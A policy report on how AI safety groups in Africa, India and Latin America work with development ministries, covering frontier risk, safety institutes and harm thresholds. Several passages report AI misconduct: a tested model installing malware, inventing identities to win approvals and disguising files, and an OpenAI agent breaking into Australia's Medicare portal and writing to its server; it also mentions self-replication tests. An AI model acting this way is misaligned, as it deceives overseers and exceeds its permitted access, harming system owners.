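# How AI safety groups in Africa, India and Latin America work with national policymakers

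## The groups, the ministries and what separates them

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Most of the people and money in it are in the United States and Britain, but since about 2022 small groups in Africa, India and Latin America have also taken up the work. They train students, publish research and try to interest their governments in dangers those governments have mostly left to others.

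The AI safety groups are newcomers. Policy institutes in some of the same cities were already advising ministries on internet access, data protection and rights, and many now work on AI too. The two kinds of organisation use similar terms and occasionally share staff, but they were founded to address different concerns.

### Frontier AI and the two kinds of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies build, mostly in the United States and China. One is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which British government scientists were testing in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The term shifts to new models as companies release them, and the abilities of older ones spread fast. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that runs those tests, compared the best closed models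 on cyber tasks with leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Frontier risk is the chance of very large harm from such models, whether through misuse (a biological, chemical or cyber attack), accident or loss of human control. A recent test at the institute makes loss of control, which sounds the most abstract of these, somewhat more concrete. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, Anthropic's model Mythos tried to install malicious software, made up identities to get people to approve its actions and rewrote files so that they looked harmless. Nobody had told it to do any of this. Researchers stopped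 the exercise after about an hour. They work under controlled conditions and usually remove many of the restrictions on public versions, so the episode is evidence of what a model may do in that setting but gives little idea of how often a released model would do the same.

Deployment risk is harm from using an AI system in a particular place. In a hypothetical example of a common worry, a lender in Nairobi buys a credit-scoring model trained only on data from salaried customers. The model rejects market traders who would have repaid, nobody at the lender can explain why, and thousands of people go without loans. Kenyan law can regulate that lender, but it can barely regulate a company in California that is testing an unreleased model. That difference causes much of the difficulty in this work.

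### What a development ministry answers for

These groups often have to persuade a ministry of ICT or digital economy. Presidents, parliaments and voters judge such a ministry by growth, jobs and public services, such as whether more people are online, start-ups are hiring, and clinics and tax offices work better than last year. In Nigeria, for example, TechCabal's *Unveiling Nigeria’s AI Collective Ecosystem* presents the AI Collective as a community of practice "to accelerate innovation and inclusion", and its launch photograph shows the minister for the digital economy, Bosun Tijani, beside the head of Data Science Nigeria, the dean of Lagos Business School and an economic officer from the US consulate. A minister in that position may well care about risk, but he will first encounter it as something that could slow adoption or embarrass a programme.

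Risks from models that foreign companies build then rank low for reasons that have little to do with ignorance, one of which is ministers' lack of leverage over those companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even Britain, with a well-staffed institute and close ties to Washington, has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. They recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access came back after 17 days. The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, although the institute itself had written that Anthropic was giving no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. A minister in Accra or Lima could fairly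 ask what his own attention to unreleased models would achieve.

Political credit also separates the groups from the ministries. A ministry gets little credit for preventing a catastrophe, especially one that would have started abroad, while a stalled broadband project is visible and has constituents who want it finished. Most of these ministries also lack the staff to form their own view of the risks. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* lists skilled researchers, evidence on local impacts, and platforms for model evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points) among the components of capacity. It argues that balancing innovation and risk is hard everywhere, but harder for African policymakers because of hurdles specific to the region.

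*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found concrete AI safety activity in only 26.8% of African states, according to the summary in *Reading Group & Discussion*, a Luma announcement for a Cape Town reading group. The summary lists risks ranging from deepfakes in elections and scarce computing power to lost jobs and environmental costs, so "AI safety" is probably a broad term in that count, and the share of African governments doing any work on frontier risk must be lower still.

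### Frontier-risk groups and responsible-AI institutes

A frontier-risk group is an organisation founded mainly to reduce frontier risk. The ILINA Program in Nairobi is a good example because its calls for applicants show how it changed. ILINA (2024), a call that did not mention ministries, presented the programme as a way of finding talented Africans to work on "large and neglected problems", meaning animal welfare and global catastrophic risk, especially from AI and biology. These are priorities of effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to the causes it judges most effective and is a main source of funds for groups of this type. ILINA ran a 12-week seminar for undergraduates, in Nairobi or online, and paid recent graduates $3,500 each for a research project of at least 20 hours a week. Its alumni went on to other fellowships, including that of GovAI, a research centre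 on AI governance in Britain.

By the fourth round, the seminar was a course in AI safety governance, and ILINA's syllabus started from the premise that AI "could pose catastrophic risks to human safety". The fifth call for applications listed African policymaking as one of seven governance topics. For that topic, ILINA asked for projects that guide policymakers towards rules in line with AI safety aims, and suggested that applicants use evaluation results and data on AI's effects in African countries. The policy work therefore grew out of a talent programme, and the people doing it probably know the research better than they know the civil service.

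The other African groups of this type have a similar build. AI Safety South Africa exists to develop talent in Southern Africa "for AI risk preparedness". Its end-of-year evening in Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks*, had one talk on steering a language model, one on cheap ways to test whether AI agents can copy themselves and survive on their own, and one on what South Africa should borrow from the European Union's AI Act. AI Safety Nigeria runs reading groups, boot camps and fellowships and offers policymakers research-based guidance. Its funding appeal, Manifund's *Learn & Launch*, on a site where donors back charitable projects, names a co-executive director who also manages fellowships for Effective Altruism South Africa and a programme lead who builds the movement's community in Nigeria. (AI Safety Hub Nigeria, the body behind ASH Nigeria's *Young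 African researchers working on AI*, is apparently a separate organisation with a very similar name.)

The Centre for AI Security and Access (CASA) fits the type less neatly. It was founded to reconcile fair access to advanced AI with the security precautions such systems need, and fair access is part of what a development ministry wants. Sumaya Nur Adan, the researcher behind CASA, came to the subject through law. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Sumaya Nur Adan* lists her earlier posts as an adviser on AI risk in the British government and a summer fellow at GovAI.

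Responsible-AI institutes start instead from rights, inclusion and development. Research ICT Africa in Cape Town spent years on telecoms regulation and the cost of getting online before it took up AI. These institutes tend to employ social scientists and lawyers with a record in public policy, and their money comes largely from aid agencies and research funders. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* shows the usual pattern. The University of Cape Town leads the hub in partnership with the Global Center, and Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre pay for the programme behind it. Both types of group depend largely on foreign money, but African ministries have dealt with the aid agencies for decades and may never have heard of the philanthropists.

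The hub also shows how hard it is to tell from the word "safety" what a group works on. UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* dates its launch to 28 September 2025 and quotes Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI initiative, on getting Africa's priorities into global debates. The research programme in UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* consists of studies of gender-based violence that involves AI, tools that detect disinformation in African languages, red-teaming of models trained in Africa, and more computing power for researchers. Almost all of this concerns deployment risk, though a funder in London might assume from the hub's name that it works on frontier risk.

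People often work on both AI safety and responsible AI. The African agenda paper has 25 authors, including Adan, ILINA coordinator Cecil Abungu, and staff of the Global Center, Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, Abungu's research covers liability for highly capable AI, the role of global south countries in governing catastrophic risk, and algorithmic discrimination, a classic responsible-AI subject. One junior scholar works for both ILINA and the university's AI initiative on the risk that AI systems manipulate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, an organiser in Ibadan who leads AI safety work in Nigeria describes a daily job of deploying AI in poorly resourced health care and building language tools. The organiser writes that people usually react with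 a polite pause and some doubt about whether this is AI safety.

It helps policymakers to know which harm each of these groups was set up to prevent. Joint papers and shared staff do not change a group's purpose much, but they mean that a ministry may hear an argument about frontier risk from a responsible-AI institute, or one about responsible AI from a frontier-risk group.

### The main groups in the three regions

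| Group | Base | Founded | Type | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Nairobi | 2022 | Frontier-risk | Seminar, paid fellowship, governance research |
| AI Safety South Africa | Cape Town | by 2025 | Frontier-risk | Training and fellowships in technical safety and governance |
| Centre for AI Security and Access | – | – | Frontier-risk, with an access agenda | Work on sharing AI's benefits securely |
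| AI Safety Nigeria | Nigeria | – | Frontier-risk | Courses, mentoring, reading groups |
| Global Center on AI Governance | South Africa | by 2025 | Responsible-AI | Policy research, African safety hub |
| Research ICT Africa | Cape Town | early 2000s | Responsible-AI | Research on digital policy and regulation |
| CeRAI (Centre for Responsible AI), IIT Madras | Chennai | 2023 | Responsible-AI, in a university | Technical and policy research |
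| Digital Futures Lab | Goa | about 2021 | Responsible-AI | Research on technology and society |
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | Buenos Aires | 2022 or later | Frontier-risk | Courses, research sprints, student scholarships |
| CEGIA | Brazil | 2022 or later | Frontier-risk | Building the field, AI governance debates |
| ITS Rio (Institute for Technology and Society) | Rio de Janeiro | 2013 | Responsible-AI | Research on technology law and policy |
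| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Spain | 2022 or later | Frontier-risk, among other catastrophes | Spanish-language research on global catastrophic risk |

"By 2025" means that the group was at work in that year and may be older; a dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

Groups in this field close without much notice. Condor Camp, a Brazilian-founded training programme, and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, which took in some ILINA alumni, have both wound down. The evidence of recent activity is uneven across the twelve groups in the table. ILINA has reached its fifth intake, which would fall in 2026 if it has held one every year since 2022. AI Safety South Africa ended 2025 with plans for the next year, and the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University has reported a joint workshop with it. The Global Center and Research ICT Africa published together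 in August 2025. The Buenos Aires hub was growing in 2026, and the other three Latin American groups were still working. The table shows that CASA, AI Safety Nigeria, CeRAI and Digital Futures Lab exist, but not that they were active this year.

### AI safety institutes and their international network

When frontier-risk groups ask a government to set up a new body, they usually want something like an AI safety institute, a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises ministers. Britain announced the first in November 2023. It is not a regulator and does not approve or ban anything. Under voluntary agreements, companies give its researchers access to models before release. The researchers test the models on hard tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and send the results to the developers, who can then tighten their safeguards. The institute also publishes Inspect,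 a free software framework for running such tests, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use. For a small country, Inspect may be more useful than early access to a model.

The British and American government AI institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's now has "Security" in its title. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The technical work has continued. On 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre asked for public comment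 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user.

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the institutes' international network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) described the network's first meeting, planned for San Francisco that November, as a gathering of technical experts. The founding mission statement, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, committed members to work together on research, testing and guidance, and to share the benefits of AI with countries "at all stages of development".

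In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, links testing to public trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to jobs and business opportunities, an argument a digital economy ministry could also make. The network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul that the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. Its members are still the original ten: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. No Latin American state belongs, and neither does India, which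 has set up its own institute.

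## Making the case to a government that builds no frontier models

When a group in Nairobi or Buenos Aires asks a minister to take frontier AI risk seriously, it has to explain what difference that would make if the country builds no frontier models. Researchers associated with the ILINA Program have tried to answer this in two papers.

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan challenged the assumption, which they saw behind most research on AI governance, that countries of the global south can play only a marginal part. They thought India, Singapore and certain coalitions of states could matter a good deal. They asked readers to accept as plausible that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, citing others' arguments for this rather than making their own. Much of the case for concern came a year later, when the Centre for International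 Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level, which they expected within five to ten years.

The two papers together yield an argument with four premises:

1. Exposure: severe harm from frontier AI would cross borders, so a country can suffer it without building the models.
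2. Vulnerability: countries with weaker institutions would suffer more than rich ones.
3. Leverage: these countries hold levers that could change how companies build and release the models.
4. Priority: using those levers is worth some of a ministry's scarce time and staff.

A government needs all four before it has a reason to act on frontier risk. For instance, a minister who accepts that the country is exposed and vulnerable but thinks it has no leverage has a reason to prepare for harm, perhaps by replacing old government servers, but little reason to send an official to a conference on training runs.

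### Exposure

The CIGI paper's evidence that harm crosses borders comes mostly from earlier technologies. In Myanmar, the share of people online rose from less than 1 per cent in 2011 to about 44 per cent in 2020. Internet access brought information and work, but some people used platforms designed elsewhere to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. The paper predicts that businesses and governments everywhere will adopt highly capable AI in the same way. It argues that a state probably could not keep the technology out, since users can get round a block with a virtual private network, as some do in China.

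That covers products that people choose to use. A less familiar frontier risk is that a model a company is still running internally could harm a country that never bought it. In 2026 this happened to Australia, which trains no frontier models.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the portal's server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of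 files, and created a small test file on the server.

Nobody in Australia noticed the episode. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs, but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The company used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it roughly eight days later.

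The damage was small. The portal holds aggregate figures on healthcare use, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Cyprus Mail that the incident seemed a significant escalation from similar ones in the months before (*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

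Both can be right. The case is good evidence that a company's internal work in one country can unintentionally lead to a break-in at a government agency in another. It is much weaker evidence of severe harm, because going from a statistics portal to a catastrophe would take a more capable agent, a more sensitive system and a failure to stop the agent in time, each of which is uncertain. A group that shows the case to a minister should acknowledge this limit itself, because the minister's advisers will easily find Marles's remark.

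On biological attack, the CIGI paper warns that a future model could give an unskilled person step-by-step directions for making a more transmissible pathogen. Contagious diseases cross borders, so a sceptic would instead ask how likely a model is to provide that help, and neither paper gives an estimate.

### Vulnerability

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues describe six harms, and they connect five of them to weaknesses that many poorer countries already have:

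- Countries that export cheap labour could lose their advantage if companies automated the work and brought it home, with IT services and telemarketing at particular risk.
- Armed conflict could become deadlier in regions that already have most of it. Africa had around 31 conflicts involving states in 2020.
- Governments could watch and censor people cheaply where courts are corrupt and data protection law is missing or unenforced.
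- AI systems could manipulate people more easily where trust in technology is high and schooling is short. Adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66 per cent in 2020, against 89 per cent worldwide.
- Models that learn mainly from Western data and Western judgments could push other cultures further to the margins.

The remaining harm is mass death, possibly human extinction, caused by a system whose goals its makers failed to align with human values. This harm does not depend on weak institutions, since good courts would not protect Canada from extinction. The paper argues that mass death would be especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it. This is a sound point about fairness, but it does not make those countries more vulnerable. The vulnerability premise therefore best supports worries about jobs, war and repression, which a ministry may already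 have, and gives the least support to worries about loss of control, which many frontier-risk groups care about most.

The evidence varies even among the other five. The claim about manipulation applies older research on who believes false news to a kind of AI that did not exist at the time. Poverty also protects a country in some ways, because having few digital services gives attackers fewer targets. The paper addresses one version of this objection, that armed groups in poorer countries will lack the knowledge and computing power for advanced AI weapons. It argues that outsiders will supply these groups, as Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates are accused of supplying drones and weapons in Sudan, and that prices will fall.

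Australia is a useful comparison for the claim about institutions. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre, and its testers helped confirm the flaw within five days of OpenAI's email, yet nobody there had noticed the intrusion for twelve weeks. The portal was old, and the people monitoring it were presumably looking for other things. A poorer state would probably not have detected the agent any sooner, and it would have been less able to respond. Australia could investigate, demand explanations from the company's chief executive and have several agencies review its arrangements.

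The most persuasive statement of the vulnerability premise comes from a critic of the frontier-risk agenda. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), an engagement lead at Research ICT Africa and a member of the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, argues that transparency reports and voluntary commitments work only where regulators, courts and a free press impose consequences based on what companies disclose. In countries without those institutions, she says, the same measures stop working or do new harm. A development-focused ministry can check that claim against its own experience, but it cannot check a forecast about superhuman machines that way.

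### Leverage

A minister will press hardest on what leverage the government has. Abungu, Malonza and Adan describe in detail what a government could do, while the CIGI paper has a short list near its end.

| Lever | Paper | Where it could apply | Precedent in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the use of public supercomputers, such as reporting large training runs and pausing dangerous ones | 2023 | India | The European Union's rules for its own machines |
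| Duties on private owners of supercomputers to report large runs and check their customers | 2023 | India | None |
| Penalties, random inspections and cooperation with foreign regulators at data centres | 2023 | India, Brazil, South Africa, South-East Asia | None |
| Stronger labour rules and higher taxes for data labelling | 2023 | Kenya, Uganda, India | None |
| Risk assessment, monitoring and sometimes approval for developers who adapt powerful open models | 2023 | India, Singapore | Reporting duties in cybersecurity law |
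| Shaping treaties, international bodies and the narratives behind them | 2023 | Any state, in coalition | Trade, climate and nuclear diplomacy |
| Expert study groups on highly capable AI | 2024 | Any state | None |
| National and regional policies and laws that address these risks | 2024 | Any state | None |
| Coalitions to press companies and Western governments | 2024 | Any state | None |

The CIGI authors add that researchers and civil society can press their own governments, and Western ones, from outside.

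Countries differ greatly in how much leverage they have. Abungu, Malonza and Adan rely mainly on India, whose fastest public supercomputer ranked 75th in the world in 2023, and on Singapore, which the CIGI authors exclude from their definition of the global south. In the 2023 index of national AI capacity that they cite, Singapore came third overall, while South Africa was 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last at 62nd. Arguments based on India's supercomputers would be of little use to a ministry in Accra or Lima.

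The argument about data centres applies to more countries, but the paper's evidence for it is mixed. The paper cites an estimate that only 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide had the 10 megawatts needed to house an AI supercomputer, and argues that several in the global south qualified, including one of Amazon's in South Africa. That threshold dates from 2023, and frontier training has needed more power with each generation, so fewer would qualify now. The paper also concedes that OpenAI apparently trained GPT-3 in Ohio and GPT-4 in Iowa, and that American regulation is probably the main way to control American companies, with other governments helping to enforce it.

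The proposal on data labelling has a more awkward problem. Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns from the rankings, partly to make models less harmful. Low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya do much of the ranking and labelling. Abungu, Malonza and Adan suggest raising wages and taxes there, so that building highly capable AI costs more. But if human feedback becomes more expensive, a company could use less of it, move the work to another poor country or replace the workers with feedback from other AI systems, which the three acknowledge some companies were already doing. They also grant that the leading companies may simply pay. To overcome a government's reluctance to tax one of its own industries, they suggest incentives through aid and loan conditions, which would give critics an example of an imported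 agenda. Better wages and psychological support for the workers are worth having for their own sake, and a labour ministry could defend them without mentioning frontier risk.

International negotiation is the means of influence with an established record. In 2001 African states asked the World Trade Organization's council on intellectual property to hold a special session on patents and access to medicines. Later that year the members declared that countries could license generic drugs without the patent holder's consent, and a 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import them. At the Paris climate talks in 2015 India led the demand that rich countries take on stricter duties than poor ones, and the final agreement reflects this.

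These successes are encouraging, but in both cases poorer states sought and won lighter obligations for themselves. Frontier-risk groups want coalitions that would press rich countries and their companies to accept heavier ones. The closest parallel in the 2023 paper is the Non-Aligned Movement's work on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where states without nuclear weapons pressed those that had them. Abungu, Malonza and Adan credit the movement with making the treaty's review process fairer, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons. They also recognize that coalitions could work against safety. If governments come to believe that highly capable AI is essential for development, they may ask for weaker international rules, as they once asked for weaker patents.

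As for levers that apply to AI itself, neither paper has an example of a developing country using one. The CIGI authors wrote in December 2024 that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the global south had even investigated the use of AI in its society. Australia, much richer and a close ally of the United States, is therefore the more instructive case:

- Its parliament questioned the companies. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a joint committee and described new internal controls, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.
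- On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose large penalties.
- The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions closer scrutiny of data centres, with new laws to start from 2027.
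- Before the breach, Australia had refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption from copyright law for training their models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

Most of this is still a plan. As Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out, the recommendation is only that the government should "consider" making reporting mandatory. The government has not published the review's findings. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, so creating one would not prove that Australia can make them do something they dislike. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the police statement it cites was only that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Chiodo's advice was to consider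 enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. That may be the most practical suggestion for a country with little legislative time, if it has such laws and police who can enforce them.

The premise that these governments have leverage is the weakest of the four. India has some of its own. Judging by trade and climate talks, most other countries in the three regions could gain some by acting together, but few could do much alone. Australia's influence also came partly from being the victim, which a ministry cannot plan for.

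### Priority

Even if a lever works, using it takes officials' time that could go to something else. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who are among the best-known critics of the extinction debate, object that it draws attention and money away from people whom AI systems already harm. They also argue that it lets AI companies pose as guardians against a future machine while avoiding responsibility for their current products. They place effective altruism in a family of ideologies that they trace back to eugenics, though this criticism applies more to the groups' funders than to the four premises.

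The objection is stronger in a small ministry than in Washington. Suppose the ministry employs three people who understand AI. If one of them joins an expert study group on highly capable systems, the ministry loses a third of its capacity to examine a faulty welfare algorithm. The critics' best evidence here comes from the CIGI paper, which argues that poorer countries are vulnerable because AI expertise and money are scarce there and other priorities are endless. The same scarcity means that each hour spent on frontier risk takes more away from other work.

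One argument from defenders of research on catastrophic risk is that its funding is additional. A foreign donor who pays for this research in Nairobi would probably not have paid for an audit of Kenyan lenders instead, so nobody loses a grant. This is a fair point about money, but talent and ministers' attention are limited whoever pays. For example, a law graduate who spends a fellowship on liability for highly capable AI can't use that time to work on credit scoring.

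Another reply is that the two agendas overlap. Most of the harms in the CIGI paper concern jobs, war, repression, manipulation and culture, which no development ministry would call a distraction. Some of the policies overlap too. Better conditions for data labellers would address an existing human rights complaint, and a duty to report AI incidents, if written broadly, would cover a faulty benefits system as well as a rogue agent. This is the best reply to the displacement objection, but it gives up part of the original claim. The CIGI paper argues that getting serious about AI in general will not be enough, and the more a group relies on overlap, the less it needs a separate case for frontier risk.

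The paper's main reply is that influence matters most early, because companies are building these systems now and a national government will have little control over them once anyone can reach them over the internet. The reasoning is good, but acting early only helps a government that has some influence to use.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan call catastrophic AI one of several important concerns but do not call it the most important. Read that way, their argument justifies small requests, such as one official who follows the subject, a reporting duty that includes AI agents, or a coordinated position at the United Nations. The displacement objection has little force against these requests, but it does defeat a request for a permanent frontier-risk unit in a ministry that has never investigated an ordinary AI system.

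Orembo's objection is different because she considers fears about frontier risks such as deception, biological attack and loss of control legitimate. She objects to what safety bodies measure. She distinguishes model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how the system, the institution using it and the society around them interact. Her examples of deployment risks are unfair credit scoring, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, automated welfare without appeal, and medical translation in a language nobody tested. She reports that a UN scientific panel on AI found that machines had translated antibiotics as insecticides.

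AI safety institutes concentrate on model risks, so a model can pass every frontier evaluation and the same model can still do harm in a Kenyan clinic. Orembo saw the same gap in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The session on safety was about making national frameworks compatible and left open what they should count as safe. A Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards.

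One possible reply to Orembo is that the institutes were right to specialise. A model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen is much the same in London and Lagos, so one competent laboratory can test it for everyone, but its ability to translate a prescription correctly into Hausa has to be tested in Hausa. On this view, Orembo has identified a missing institution, not a mistake by the existing ones. The reply is reasonable, but her main point holds, because governments still mistake evidence about model risks for evidence that a product is safe.

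The Medicare breach also fits her account better than the usual division between frontier and local harms. It took an agent capable of finding the flaw, a company that had left off the usual safeguards, an old server and a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Neither a laboratory capability test nor an audit of the portal alone would have covered all of that, so the case also counts against any neat separation of model risks from deployment risks, including hers. Safeguards are similarly hard to classify, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in a language not used in testing.

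Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union that would pool scarce experts, test imported systems in African conditions and involve the civil society groups that see the harm first. Frontier-risk groups could support almost all of this, but they would disagree over the budget. An institute with money for only a few tests a year should probably begin with African languages and public services, because hardly anyone else is testing those, while several richer governments already test for weapons and cyberattack risks. The best argument for keeping some frontier work in the programme is Orembo's own point that countries unable to evaluate imported systems depend on evidence that others produce. Britain's reported loss of access in September 2026 suggests that this evidence can stop arriving at short notice.

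## Restating frontier risk in terms a development ministry uses

A group that has settled on a modest request still has to word it for a development ministry. Some researchers keep the usual definition of frontier risk and measure the risk against the size of a country's economy. Others broaden "safety" to cover elections, jobs, language and climate, or present the loss of human control as a new form of an old complaint, dependency on richer countries. These approaches make the subject easier for a ministry to take up, but they can also leave out loss of control altogether.

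### Measuring harm against the size of the economy

AI companies publish safety policies that define how much harm counts as severe. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a similar one. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) calculates what such damage would mean for a small economy. A loss of $200 billion would equal about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output but about 150 per cent of Kenya's. A company could therefore follow its policy exactly and never test for a disaster large enough to ruin Kenya.

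The researchers would instead define "critical harm" as the grave injury or death of thousands of people, or an economic loss equal to 5 per cent of a country's GDP. Finance ministries already express the cost of droughts and floods as a share of GDP, so the measure needs little explanation. The 5 per cent figure is a judgment, which the researchers call debatable. They wanted a loss large enough to exclude ordinary failures but small enough that a country could probably recover.

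To decide how many deaths count as critical harm, they looked at recent mass killings in Africa. Boko Haram fighters killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days, and the crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election killed at least 3,000 in five months. They therefore count hundreds of deaths within weeks as critical harm too. Burundi's 2015 political crisis, which killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people over a year, would probably meet neither condition.

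California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both state laws on frontier AI, set their economic threshold at $1 billion. The table compares the 5 per cent threshold with that figure and with $200 billion, the low end of the companies' "hundreds of billions". The GDP figures for São Tomé and Príncipe, Kenya and Britain come from Ireri and colleagues; those for Malawi, Brazil and India are round numbers.

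| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | Compared with the laws' $1 billion | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | Far lower | 0.02% |
| Malawi | about $12 billion | $600 million | Lower | 0.3% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 6.5 times higher | 3% |
| Brazil | about $2 trillion | $100 billion | 100 times higher | 50% |
| Britain | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 180 times higher | 90% |
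| India | about $4 trillion | $200 billion | 200 times higher | 100% |

For Malawi and Kenya, the 5 per cent threshold is a clear improvement on the company policies. But in any economy with a GDP above $20 billion, it is more permissive than the $1 billion threshold in the American laws. If Kenya wrote it into law, a $5 billion disaster would not count, although it is five times the size that California's law treats as catastrophic. The American laws also set lower thresholds for deaths, with California's starting at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured and New York's at one hundred. A Kenyan drafter could use whichever economic figure is lower.

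In India, the threshold of 5 per cent of GDP is about the same as the one the companies already use, so a group in Chennai gains nothing by adopting it. The group might do better to use the GDP of a single Indian state, though Ireri and colleagues do not discuss that.

Their recommendation on thresholds is for the companies, which a ministry cannot compel. A ministry has more influence when a company wants to work in its country. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to put AI tools into 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. A health ministry negotiating its part in such a programme could ask how large a failure the company has tested for.

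### How harm would reach the country

A threshold defines how bad an outcome has to be, but a minister will also want to know how an AI system could cause it. Ireri and colleagues explain this with a model common in disaster planning, in which a hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is where the two meet.

The researchers use malaria as an example. In 1955 the World Health Organization began a global programme to eradicate the disease, using largely the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The hazard was the same there, but the disease affected many more areas, and weak public health systems still had to treat existing cases while money went to eradication. The researchers think AI companies may be repeating the mistake by testing models for conditions in rich countries and assuming the results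 hold elsewhere.

Suppose an armed faction uses an AI model to write incitement in several local languages. The faction's use of the model is the hazard. The vulnerability is a district with ethnic grievances and no fact-checkers, and the exposure is everyone who hears the messages on the radio or receives them by text. People can be exposed without being online, so low internet use protects a country less than one might expect.

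The model also applies to services that governments run themselves. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against a WHO benchmark of 4.45. A system that performed well in a fully staffed hospital could give bad advice in a clinic where nobody has time to check it, and the failure could spread to services that depend on the clinic. This is plausible, but Ireri and colleagues infer it from the state of the infrastructure and have no example of an AI error spreading this way.

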